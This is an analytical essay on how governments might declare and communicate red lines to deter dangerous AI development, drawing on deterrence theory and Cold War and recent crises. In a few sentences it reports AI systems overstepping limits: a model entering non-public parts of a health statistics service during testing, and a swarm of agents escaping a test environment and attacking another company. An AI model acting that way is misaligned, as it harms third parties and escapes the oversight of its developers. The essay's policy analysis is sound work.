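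Barrett and Dannenberg compare the threshold to a punishment imposed by nature, which deters only when the threshold's position is fairly certain. But the comparison with a threat between states is loose. Nature's punishment is automatic, while a government may decide not to carry out its threat. The students were also failing to cooperate with one another, whereas a single rival deciding whether to stop has nobody to free-ride on. The experiments fit better where several companies or countries are approaching the same line and each hopes the others will slow down.

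In other respects, real vagueness is worse than the laboratory kind. The students knew that every value in the range was equally likely, whereas a government guessing at a rival's unstated threshold does not know the odds. In a related experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when the threshold was known, and the harm from uncertainty was particularly severe when players did not know the odds.

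A state might hope to declare a vague threshold at first and clarify it later. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested something close to this with 240 people in groups of six. Over ten rounds, they paid into a common fund to reach a threshold that could be anywhere from $0 to $240. In round six, some groups unexpectedly learned a narrower range. A range of $84 to $156 did not restore cooperation, while a range of $108 to $132 helped, though not reliably. A late clarification may therefore have to be very precise to help. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than none at all, which gives a state some reason to prefer a vague declaration to silence.

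### Cuba, 1962

On 4 September 1962, as large quantities of Soviet arms arrived in Cuba, President Kennedy said in a press statement that there was no evidence of offensive ground-to-ground missiles there, and that if there were, "the gravest issues would arise". He gave a similar warning on 13 September. Both warnings came too late to deter the decision to send nuclear missiles, which the Soviet leadership had made in the late spring. Soviet ships had been sailing since July, and to comply, Nikita Khrushchev would have had to reverse an operation involving tens of thousands of men.

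Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, later said that the president had drawn the line where he thought the Soviets would not go. Sorensen suggested that if Kennedy had known they were sending 40 missiles, he might have announced with great fanfare that the United States would not tolerate 100. A line well beyond what a rival plans to do is safe to declare, but it does not deter the rival from carrying out those plans.

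Kennedy was fairly clear about the missiles and vague about how he would respond to them. Once American aircraft had photographed the missiles in October, his clarity added to the pressure to act that Sagan describes. Because he had left the response vague, he could choose a naval blockade when several of his advisers wanted air strikes. Over the following days his administration drew further lines, again often combining a clear demand with an unclear penalty. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, writes that historians who once saw an American victory now describe "a dangerous draw" that owed something to luck.

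Governments often combine clear demands with vague penalties. Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Valentin Krustev collected threats of economic sanctions made between 1971 and 2000. About 74 per cent were specific about the demand, but only 47 per cent were specific about the penalty. Threats with specific demands succeeded more often than the rest. This only suggests that clear demands help, because governments may make them mainly when they expect to get their way.

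### Syria, 2012 and 2013

When a reporter asked about Syria's chemical weapons in August 2012, President Obama said his red line was seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this would change his calculus. He did not say how many weapons would cross the line or how his calculus would change. The public remembered a simpler statement, that the United States would attack if Bashar al-Assad used chemical weapons.

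Syrian forces then used small amounts of chemical weapons. In June 2013 the White House concluded that they had done so several times, killing between 100 and 150 people, and promised military support to the rebels. On 21 August a much larger sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people by the American count. Obama prepared air strikes, then decided to ask Congress first, and then accepted an agreement, brokered with Russia, under which Syria gave up its declared chemical arsenal of about 1,300 tonnes.

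Although Obama's threat was vague, critics at home and abroad held him to a simple, exact version of it and said that he had broken his word. The vagueness also did not make Assad noticeably cautious, since he could start with small attacks and watch the response. But the threat did help in the weeks after Ghouta, when Assad had good reason to fear a strike. Washington used that fear to get him to give up chemical weapons that a few days of bombing would probably not have destroyed, though Syria kept some back and used sarin again in 2017.

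In *The Thick Red Line*, Lewis and Tertrais (2017) leave open whether the American policy was wise, but say the United States bungled its execution and unnecessarily harmed relations with France. French aircraft had been ready to take part when Obama sought approval from Congress. Allies, like rivals, need to know what a threat means, and they may commit themselves to their own interpretation of it.

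### Iran's enriched uranium

Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, set a much more exact threshold. On 27 September 2012 he held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. He said Iran must not complete the stage of enriching uranium to about 20 per cent, a short step from weapons-grade material. Analysts took this to mean about 240 kilograms of this uranium, enough for one bomb after further enrichment.

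Hymans and Gratias contrast Obama's position, that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon, with Netanyahu's, that it must not have the capability to make one. They argue that Netanyahu's view treats having enough highly enriched uranium as essentially equivalent to having a bomb. Each leader had a definite line in mind, but Iran could not be sure which one, if crossed, would bring an attack.

For a year Iran behaved much like the rival in the example with an exact line at 100. Its usable stock of 20 per cent uranium rose from about 90 kilograms in August 2012 to just under 200 in November 2013. It had produced some 400 kilograms in all, but it turned much of this into oxide, which it used to make fuel for a research reactor. Turning the oxide back would have taken time. Netanyahu's warning may have been one reason for the conversion, but Iran also needed the fuel, was under heavy sanctions and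 was negotiating with Washington. Meanwhile it installed thousands more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The line did not cover these, and they shortened the time Iran would need to make a bomb.

An interim agreement removed the 20 per cent stock in 2014, and a fuller one in 2015 capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent. After Trump withdrew from the 2015 agreement in 2018, Iran gradually abandoned its limits. It resumed enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021 and went to 60 per cent in April. By the autumn of 2022 it had more than 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, well past Netanyahu's line, and Israel had not bombed Iran's enrichment plants. In August 2024, Noronha (2024) still urged American policymakers in *Blocking the Breakout* to work out how they might "identify, declare, and enforce" a red line.

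Israel attacked in June 2025, many years after Iran had passed the point at which Netanyahu had threatened in 2012 to use force. The United States joined in by bombing three nuclear sites. Iran then had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. At the end of the year international inspectors still could not verify what had become of it, and in 2026 Iran was at war with both countries again.

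Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that early efforts against an Iranian bomb focused too much on setting a red line, reflecting a preference for tangible indicators over attention to an opponent's goals. Later history partly supports this. Iran reduced its stockpile when an agreement gave it reasons to, and expanded it when those reasons went away. But inspectors could at least measure whether the stockpile had reached 240 kilograms, and AI offers few indicators as good.

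### Whether an AI threshold can be exact

MIRI gives three tests for a red line: the rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing it, the declaring state can monitor it, and the declaring state can communicate it clearly. It thinks MAIM's line at an intelligence recursion does badly on all three. Like Delaney, it expects progress to come in steps too small to justify an attack. A government that waits for fully automated research is reacting at the last possible moment.

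Setting the threshold at an earlier capability creates other difficulties. Companies can get closer to automating AI research without trying to, because a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, such as finding flaws in software. They can also improve a model considerably after its main training, with new techniques or by connecting it to tools. A company could therefore cross an exact threshold by accident, and a foreign government would have to detect this from a distance.

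The AI Frontiers essay on observability argues that a rival's AI progress is hard to measure. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data. DeepSeek's developers, for example, partly credited better algorithms for the cheap model that surprised Washington. Progress may also come in sudden spurts, and in the United States alone it is spread across at least a dozen laboratories, some with several sites. Governments can also release false information to make their own progress look slower.

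More spying may not solve the problem, since a spy measuring a laboratory's progress looks much like one stealing its secrets. Counting chips alone could also mislead. In the essay's hypothetical example, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and Washington mistakes this for a rush to build superintelligence and orders sabotage.

An exact line works like a vague one if the state that declares it cannot observe its rival's progress accurately. Suppose China declares a line at 100 on the capability index, but its estimates of American progress may be wrong by up to 40 points in either direction, with every error equally likely. An American project at 85 then has a 31 per cent chance of looking like a violation, the same as when the line could lie anywhere from 60 to 140. American officials who understood this would face the same gamble as before. China would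 be worse off than with a vague declaration, because it would have publicly committed to act on a number it could not measure accurately.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines announced in advance. They point out that most law depends on deliberately loose words such as "reasonable", while tax law, which avoids them, is particularly fragile. Governments could start with a loose threshold and use continuing talks to explain how they would respond to specific developments.

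The comparison with law leaves out the courts. Drivers can learn what "reasonable" care means from the thousands of cases judges have decided, and a judge will rule on their own case before any penalty. No court does this for the United States and China, so the side that had been vague would decide what its own words meant, probably in a hurry and from secret evidence. Talks could partly replace a court if they were frequent and detailed enough, but the experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues suggests that a little clarification helps little.

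Hendrycks and Khoja also expect inspections to eventually allow more precise thresholds. MIRI objects that this is circular, because in MAIM the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspection, but a state needs inspection to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can begin with what each country can find out for itself and develop into a system of international verification. That is possible, but the most dangerous mistakes would then come at the start, when each side knows least.

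MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of computing power in data centres. Outsiders can observe both fairly well, so the line could be exact. But it would also forbid a lot of harmless and profitable work, which would make a rival harder to deter. It might also miss a project like DeepSeek's, which achieved more than one would expect from its hardware.

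### A secret policy and a public one

A government can be exact in one document and vague in another. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues recommend this for the United States in *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), an agenda that draws on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. The experts placed a national AI deterrence strategy among the ten most important priorities in AI security. The strategy would include a detailed, largely classified policy to guide officials across the government and a concise public statement, "deliberately less specific", to influence adversaries.

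The strategy is meant to stop other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI, not from building their own. Its triggers would include the theft of model weights and attacks on AI infrastructure, and its responses would include economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. If China sabotaged an American data centre to enforce a threshold, it would trigger these responses, so the strategy is almost the opposite of MAIM.

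Dividing the policy into two parts could still work for a threshold on a rival's development. The classified part could settle in advance what would count as a crossing, how sure officials would have to be and who would decide, so that they would not have to argue about this during a crisis. Gekker and colleagues note that no office in the American government is currently responsible for extending existing deterrence policies to AI. They also say that the United States can usually identify who carried out a major cyber operation but finds it harder to prove in public, so the policy would have to cover cases in which the accused state denies responsibility.

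A vague public statement works better for deterring theft of AI models than for deterring their development. People who steal model weights know that they are stealing, so they don't need a definition to stop. A laboratory training a better model may not know whether a foreign government would consider it a step too far, and it cannot comply with a limit that appears only in a classified document. A threshold on development would therefore need a more specific public trigger, or some other way of informing the rival. The threatened response could stay vague with fewer drawbacks, as it did over Cuba. Gekker and colleagues take a similar view, writing that clearly signalling red lines can shape an adversary's behaviour, while keeping response options and intelligence sources secret preserves flexibility.

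They also warn that naming certain AI assets as strategic may draw attention to both their value and their weakness. A threshold on development carries a similar risk, because a government that announced exactly which capability it would fight to prevent would show its rival which one it feared most.

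## Public statements or private warnings

A state can declare a threshold to its rival in a public speech or a private message. A speech also reaches allies, who can prepare for a crisis; companies, which can protect or move a project; and investors, who may reconsider funding a data centre that a foreign power has threatened to destroy. The state stakes its reputation with all of these audiences, but it also makes complying humiliating for the rival. If China publicly demanded that an American company stop an intelligence recursion, the president's opponents would call stopping it a surrender to blackmail.

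After a private warning, the president could stop the company and give another reason, such as a fault found in testing. China could also let the matter drop without embarrassment. But either government could later deny that the warning happened, and the officials who receive it may not believe the messenger, as in 1950, when China warned Washington through India.

### Why a rival may yield to a private threat

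*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) explains why governments make secret threats, even though these should be worth very little if leaders make threats believable by risking punishment at home. Earlier models included a domestic audience only for the state making the threat, and Kurizaki added one for the state receiving it.

The game has three steps. The sender first chooses whether to leave things alone, make a private threat or make a public one. The receiver, who does not know whether the sender would really fight, then yields or refuses. If the receiver refuses, the sender either fights or backs down. Voters or colleagues punish a sender who backs down or a receiver who yields, but only if the threat was public.

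Making a threat public discourages bluffing, which makes the threat more credible, but it also makes giving in harder. Kurizaki found that a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, writes that the motive for secrecy is to avoid arousing public feeling in the threatened state.

In the earlier example of an American recursion, stopping was worth 20 to the United States, and officials would stop if they put China's willingness to attack at about 0.74 or more. Suppose that yielding to a public threat would humiliate the president at home and so reduce the value of stopping by 20. Stopping is then worth 0, and officials would stop only if they put China's willingness at about 0.93 or more. If they put it at 0.8 after a private warning and at 0.95 after a public one, both warnings work. If the humiliation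 would reduce the value of stopping by 30, the public warning fails even if officials are certain that China would attack, but the private one still works.

The private warning would fail if officials thought it was probably a bluff and put China's willingness at only 0.7. A private warning suits a state whose rival already takes it fairly seriously but does not know its threshold. A state that nobody believes has more reason to speak publicly.

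Kurizaki's example is the dispute over the boundary between Alaska and Canada. In 1903 a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and a British judge, Lord Alverstone, met to settle it. President Theodore Roosevelt privately let British ministers know that he would enforce the American claim with troops if the tribunal did not agree. Alverstone voted with the Americans on most points, and Britain could present the result as a legal ruling. Alverstone insisted that he had followed the evidence, so it is hard to know how much the threat contributed. The secrecy helped London more than Canada, where the public was furious.

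### Reputations for honesty and secret promises

A private bluff can still hurt a state if its rival remembers it. *The Might of the Pen* (Anne Sartori, 2003) treats diplomacy as a game that the same states play repeatedly over different issues. If other states catch one bluffing, they are less likely to believe it in the near future. States therefore have reason to give way honestly on small matters and save their credibility for large ones.

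Suppose a state's bluff has a 60 per cent chance of winning a concession worth 20 and a 40 per cent chance of being caught, which would lose the state 40 in later disputes. The expected gain is 12 and the expected loss is 16, so the state does better by being honest. If later disputes mattered half as much, the expected loss would be 8 and the state would do better by bluffing.

Sartori's theory gives less support to threats over superintelligence than to threats over lesser matters, such as one stolen model, after which both governments expect to bargain again. If China's leaders believed that an American superintelligence would leave them powerless, they would expect no later disputes in which a reputation for honesty could help them. They would then have a strong reason to bluff, and American officials could work this out and doubt the threat.

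Secret promises can be credible for a different reason. Yarhi-Milo (2013) argues in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* that a leader with strong opponents at home takes a real risk by secretly reassuring an enemy, because the enemy can reveal the promise and those opponents can then punish the leader. The enemy can treat the leader's willingness to take that risk as evidence of good intentions. Yarhi-Milo's cases are Richard Nixon's assurances to China's leaders in 1972 and the talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization that led to the Oslo accord of 1993. In Beijing, Nixon's private assurances about Taiwan went further than what he was willing to say in public, where Taiwan's American supporters would have heard him.

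An American president could privately promise Beijing that Washington would not sabotage supervised Chinese research. If many members of Congress wanted to sabotage it, Beijing could do the president great harm by publishing the promise, and that risk would make the promise more convincing. Xi has no comparable opposition that foreigners can see, so a secret Chinese promise would be less convincing. Secret threats don't gain credibility in this way, because a president whose secret threat against China came out might even become more popular.

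A public threat may also make later reassurance harder. Yoder and Spaniel (2022) argue in *Costly Concealment* that a state can reassure others by keeping up a cooperative public narrative, because a hostile state loses something by hiding its hostility. A government that publicly threatens a rival's data centres gives up this way of reassuring it. One that sends the same threat privately can keep its public tone friendly, though the rival will notice the difference between the two messages.

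### Which signals officials believed

Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, tested these ideas on the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, which began when Khrushchev demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin. They digitized more than 18,000 declassified documents, which recorded what Soviet officials said in public, what they said to Americans in private, and how resolute the White House thought Moscow was. They classified the documents using statistical learning, in which a computer learns to sort texts by their wording. They then compared changes in the White House's assessments with Soviet statements and physical actions.

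Material actions influenced the White House most, followed by private statements and then public ones. Audience costs would lead one to expect public statements to matter more than private ones. Katagiri and Min attribute the result to officials receiving far more information than they can use, and to public statements containing more noise. Khrushchev made many speeches, often with East Germans or his own party in mind, so officials in Washington had to guess which lines were meant for them, whereas a message given privately to the American ambassador was clearly meant for Washington.

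The study covers one crisis and one government's view of another. Moscow and Washington also had diplomats who met constantly, and private messages might work less well between governments that seldom talk. Still, the finding about noise applies readily to AI, since Chinese leaders often speak publicly about its dangers, and one more warning in the same terms could go unnoticed.

However, a survey experiment with 1,203 American citizens, *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, found that both kinds of threat made respondents think a country more likely to stand firm, with public threats having a slightly larger effect. The officials in the Berlin documents are a better guide to how governments react, because they had real messages to interpret and much to lose by misreading them.

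In *Assessing Credibility*, a thesis on the Cuban missile crisis, Framel (2023) found that Kennedy and Khrushchev each knew the other might bluff in private but still found some private messages credible. Public and private signals mostly agreed, and each kind helped the leaders interpret the other. Framel also quotes Nixon telling Leonid Brezhnev in 1972 to rely on what he said "in private channel, not what anyone else tells him."

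Nixon had already handled one crisis largely that way. In September 1970 American intelligence found that the Soviet Union was building a submarine base at Cienfuegos in Cuba. According to *Bargaining in Public* (Wu, 2017), the administration kept a low profile. Some details reached the press, but officials had instructions not to confirm them, and Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, played the matter down. Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador privately that Washington would not accept a base. Within two weeks Moscow replied that it was not building one, and work on the site stopped.

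Cienfuegos resembles an AI threshold more closely than most nuclear cases do, because the threat concerned something the rival was building. Moscow could stop and say that it had never started. American aircraft could photograph the harbour afterwards to check, but photographs can't show whether a rival has stopped an AI's recursive self-improvement. The case also shows that private understandings can leave the terms unclear. When Soviet diplomats asked that summer whether the 1962 settlement still held, Kissinger looked through the files and found that the two governments had never formally completed it. Soviet submarines kept visiting Cuba in later years, testing what Moscow had agreed to.

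### Warnings to Russia, autumn 2022

In the autumn of 2022 the United States used both kinds of warning at once. Russian forces were losing ground in Ukraine, and on 21 September Putin announced a partial mobilization and said he would use all available means to defend Russian territory. Four days later Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said on television that Russia would face "catastrophic consequences" if it used nuclear weapons. He added that Washington had privately told Moscow in more detail what this would mean.

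The Biden administration publicly stated a clear trigger but left the response vague, as in Bush's letter to Saddam Hussein. It gave the details of the response privately, so Sullivan could warn Moscow and reassure allies without telling voters exactly what Biden would do. Others guessed publicly at the response. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, suggested that NATO would destroy Russia's forces in Ukraine and sink its Black Sea Fleet, but he had no authority to speak for the administration.

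Several US officials delivered the messages. Bob Woodward's *War* (2024) reports that on 21 October 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin told his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu, that nuclear use would make the United States reconsider every limit it had set on its actions in Ukraine. Shoigu objected to being threatened, and Austin replied that he did not make threats. On 14 November the CIA director, William Burns, met the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in Ankara to repeat the warning. The full content of these messages is still secret.

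Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. American officials had taken the danger seriously, and Woodward reports that intelligence agencies at one point put the chance at 50 per cent if Ukraine trapped the Russian troops around Kherson. Burns later said that the risk had been genuine. But the Russian troops withdrew from Kherson in good order by 11 November, before the meeting in Ankara, so the situation that most worried Washington did not occur. Xi and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had also made known their opposition to nuclear use, and losing the support of either would have hurt Russia badly. A nuclear weapon also might not have helped Russia much on a long, thinly held front.

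It is therefore reasonable to think that the American warnings helped, but nobody outside the Kremlin can say how much, or whether the private details added anything to the public statement. Putin may never have intended to do what they warned against. The Iraqi case suggests caution, because the claim that a warning had worked there seemed much more convincing before the archives opened.

States would also need to change the combination of public statements and private warnings for AI. Everyone in Moscow knew what using a nuclear weapon meant, so Washington could use its private messages to describe the response without defining the trigger further. In a private message about a recursion, a state would first have to explain which actions its rival must avoid.

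### Private warnings about AI

Shoigu's ministry controlled Russia's forces, but no American official has the same control over a company's research. If China privately warned Washington about a recursion, the government would have to tell the laboratories. Some executives and security staff could receive the warning as classified information, but they would then have to tell researchers to stop promising work without explaining why. If the company refused, the government would need legal power to stop the work. Investors might also be entitled to know that a foreign power had threatened the company's most valuable building.

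Each additional person makes a leak more likely. If 20 people know of a warning and each has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance of a leak in that year is about 18 per cent. With 100 people, which is not many for a dozen laboratories and several government departments, it is about 63 per cent. These figures rest on the crude assumption that people leak independently. The secret also has to last much longer than Roosevelt's did, because Britain had to yield only once, over one boundary, while a laboratory would have to keep away from a recursion year after year.

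A leak would make the president look as if they had secretly obeyed Beijing, which could be worse than yielding openly. A president who expected this would value compliance less. In the example, a 63 per cent chance of losing 20 through humiliation lowers the value of stopping from 20 to about 7. The required willingness rises from 0.74 to about 0.86, roughly two-thirds of the way to the figure for a public threat. The receiving government might also leak the warning deliberately, to rally its public or to alarm its allies about China.

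Private warnings can reveal what the sender knows. American counterintelligence would learn very little from a warning that China would respond to any recursion. If China instead named a company, a building and the week the work began, American officials would know that China could detect this project. That could matter more than anything China said about its willingness to attack, since in the earlier example a detection rate of 0.5 made deterrence impossible. But the company would start looking for the spy or the compromised computer at once, and China might be unable to detect the next recursion when it began.

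Keeping such a message private gives little protection, because the rival is the party China most needs to hide its source from. Kennedy gave away less when he showed aerial photographs in 1962, because Moscow already knew that American aircraft took them. A government that wants to prove it is watching could also show evidence from satellites or published research and withhold anything it got from inside a laboratory, but the evidence it could show would seldom prove a recursion.

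A state could publish the trigger in general terms, so that laboratories know roughly which work is dangerous, and discuss its response and particular cases privately. The president could then present a decision to hold back as the company's own caution. But a published trigger is still a public demand, even without a stated penalty, so some of the humiliation would remain.

### Hotlines and the incident channel

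Private warnings need a channel that works. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. It carried teleprinter text so that nobody had to interpret speech in a hurry. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, the two governments used it both to reassure and to warn. On 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson explained that American aircraft flying toward the ship were only going to investigate. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, warned that Moscow would take "necessary actions", including military ones, if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. Johnson then sent the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

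The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 is meant for messages like Johnson's. According to EconoTimes, Bessent has said that it should let either government swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. A deterrent warning would concern the other side's models, and no public statement suggests that either government intends to send threats through the channel.

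By mid-November the governments had still not published the channel's staffing or its threshold for alerts. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, a technical event could still look like an attack. Deciding whether to send an alert could also be hard. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, US officials would have had to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report, probably before knowing what the model had done.

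A government also cannot report an error it has not noticed. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to a CNN report described in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle 2026). An alert system for AI incidents would not have helped while the Americans believed the intelligence report. An ordinary call asking Beijing about the ship might have helped, if Beijing had answered and the Americans had believed the answer.

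China has not always taken American calls in a crisis. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between US defence secretary Lloyd Austin and China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. Beijing declined, and later said the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for talks. The refusal may have been a protest, but it may also have been bureaucratic. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

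Such a delay would do more harm to an accident line than to a line for threats. A threat ought to come from the leadership and needs careful wording, so a day spent drafting it may be worthwhile. News that a model has escaped its operators' control may be useless after an hour. An accident line therefore needs technical staff on duty around the clock, with permission to say what they know and to admit when they know little. China's system gives junior officers little freedom to do that. But starting with leaders also has risks. Writing about possible talks between Trump and North Korea's Kim Jong Un, Min warned that talks that begin at a high level are less likely to stay private and more likely to turn into posturing.

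*Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026, sets out proposals for such cases by two participants in a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. He fears that one country's automated defences might respond to suspicious activity and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. A government could use the hotline to say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

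Jiang also proposes red lines against letting AI decide on nuclear use or attack nuclear command systems by itself, and protection for energy, finance and health care. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Both proposals would have the two countries limit their own conduct, with no threat attached. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by mid-September.

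AsiaOne also notes that China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, while in Washington several agencies share responsibility for it. A Chinese official might not know whether to deliver a warning to the State Department, the Pentagon or Bessent's Treasury, and a warning that reached only one of them might not reach the president in the intended form.

A declared threshold could also make states less willing to use the accident line. Suppose China had threatened to disable any data centre where AI systems trained their successors without human approval, and an American company discovered that its systems had done this overnight. Reporting it would mean admitting that the company had crossed China's threshold. Washington would probably keep quiet, and China might find out from its spies and conclude that the Americans had been hiding a deliberate project. To avoid this,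 China would have to promise not to treat an accident as a crossing if the Americans reported it promptly and stopped the work. A company caught doing this deliberately could then claim it was an accident, so China would probably want to limit how often anyone could use the exemption.

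## When a state's own laboratories approach the line

A government that calls some kind of AI work intolerable in a rival has to decide whether its own companies may do it. If Washington threatened to stop an intelligence recursion in China, Chinese officials would ask whether American laboratories had to hold back too. This constraint is called self-binding. It restricts the leading state most, because its companies reach the line first and the rival can watch how the government treats them.

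### A line in computing power

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has computing capacity equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. These figures come from *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI.

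Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the American site's capacity at 1,112,000 in August 2026. Suppose Washington declared that it would not tolerate a Chinese data centre with half that capacity, or 556,000. Horinger would be at just under 15 per cent of the line. Colossus 2 reached 556,000 in about April 2026 and had doubled that by June. Epoch AI also puts OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at more than a million, so at least two American sites would be far over the line.

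The threat would not stop anything China is about to do. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 for the site in early 2028, only a quarter of the limit. If Beijing declared the same line against the United States, that would be compellence, because American companies would have to switch off machines they already use. China could accept the limit for its own companies and give up almost nothing for years, much as its no-first-use pledge suited it when it had very few nuclear weapons.

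The line would also quickly become outdated. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when the largest was about as big as Horinger is now. Washington could keep the line equal to the size of Colossus 2 as it grows, but then SpaceX would raise China's limit every time it added chips there, and the limit would never constrain Colossus 2 itself.

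China would reach a line set in megawatts much sooner than one set in computing capacity, because Huawei's chips need more power for the same work. Horinger's computers draw 170 megawatts, which is 36 per cent of half of Colossus 2's 946 megawatts, and Epoch AI expects that share to reach 74 per cent in early 2028. More American sites would also cross a line in megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at 1,037 megawatts, above Colossus 2.

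Outsiders can at least check a line of this kind. Cottier and Bye bought satellite pictures of Horinger and counted the cooling units on the roofs to estimate how much heat the computers give off. They left out one group of buildings because it had too few cooling towers for AI chips. Coloured smears in one image indicated that the fans were turning. The result is rough, with a 90 per cent range from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is only a quarter of the line.

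### A line in automated research

A threshold tied to recursion would have to separate work that American companies already do from work they have only announced. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

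The company published a follow-up in November under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, its agents, AI systems that work through a task by themselves, completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, twice the share in March. Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

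| Possible trigger | Where OpenAI stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI agents put in more research effort than people | Crossed: 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday by mid-August |
| AI carries out well-defined research tasks under direction | Crossed by September |
| AI completes most tasks of two to four hours unaided | Nearly there: 46% in October |
| AI sets its own research questions | Goal for March 2028 |
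| AI builds its successors with little human involvement | Not reached; OpenAI does not yet know how to do this safely |

If Washington declared either of the first two triggers, OpenAI would be in breach that day. The fourth would start to bind the company in little more than a year if OpenAI keeps to its schedule. The last trigger leaves American companies the most room, but a rival that reached it might already be too far ahead to stop. Beijing can use OpenAI's reports to work out whether and when the company would cross any line that Washington proposes.

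Loss of control is no easier to use as a threshold. Kahn writes that in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some training in response. If Washington had already declared that it would disable any Chinese laboratory whose AI escaped and attacked someone, Beijing could have asked what Washington planned to do about OpenAI.

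### What the government could do about its own companies

The most demanding choice is a symmetrical line, which also forbids the declaring state's own laboratories from doing the same work. If the roles in the earlier recursion example are reversed so that Washington makes the threat, stopping is worth 20 to China. Chinese officials then stop if they put the probability that Washington is willing to attack at about 0.74 or higher.

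Stopping is worth less to China if American companies carry on, because China then falls behind by complying. If stopping is worth less than −8, China carries on even if it is certain that Washington would attack any recursion it found. China would lose less by complying if American companies stopped too, so a line that applies to both countries can work with a less convincing threat.

Enforcing the line at home would be difficult, though. The government would need legal power to halt research that has not yet harmed anyone, and inspectors who could recognize recursive self-improvement. The first company to test the line would probably be an American one with billions of dollars invested, and a president who let it proceed would signal to Beijing that the line applied only to China. Beijing could give orders to Chinese companies more easily, but it would have more trouble convincing foreigners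 that the companies had obeyed.

Donald Trump has shown little interest in such a limit. In his November 2026 speech in Shenzhen, he refused to allow strong regulation of AI but said its risks needed careful management, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) presents the refusal as aimed at global rules, so he may still be open to a purely American one. A symmetrical line would restrain American companies partly for the sake of an understanding with China, which is close to what Trump ruled out. If he adopted one anyway, the reversal would do him some political harm, and Beijing might take the line more seriously for that reason.

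Some in the industry would not object. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, and the laboratories have begun to discuss a common standard for limits. A company that fears its competitors more than regulation might welcome a rule that stopped every company.

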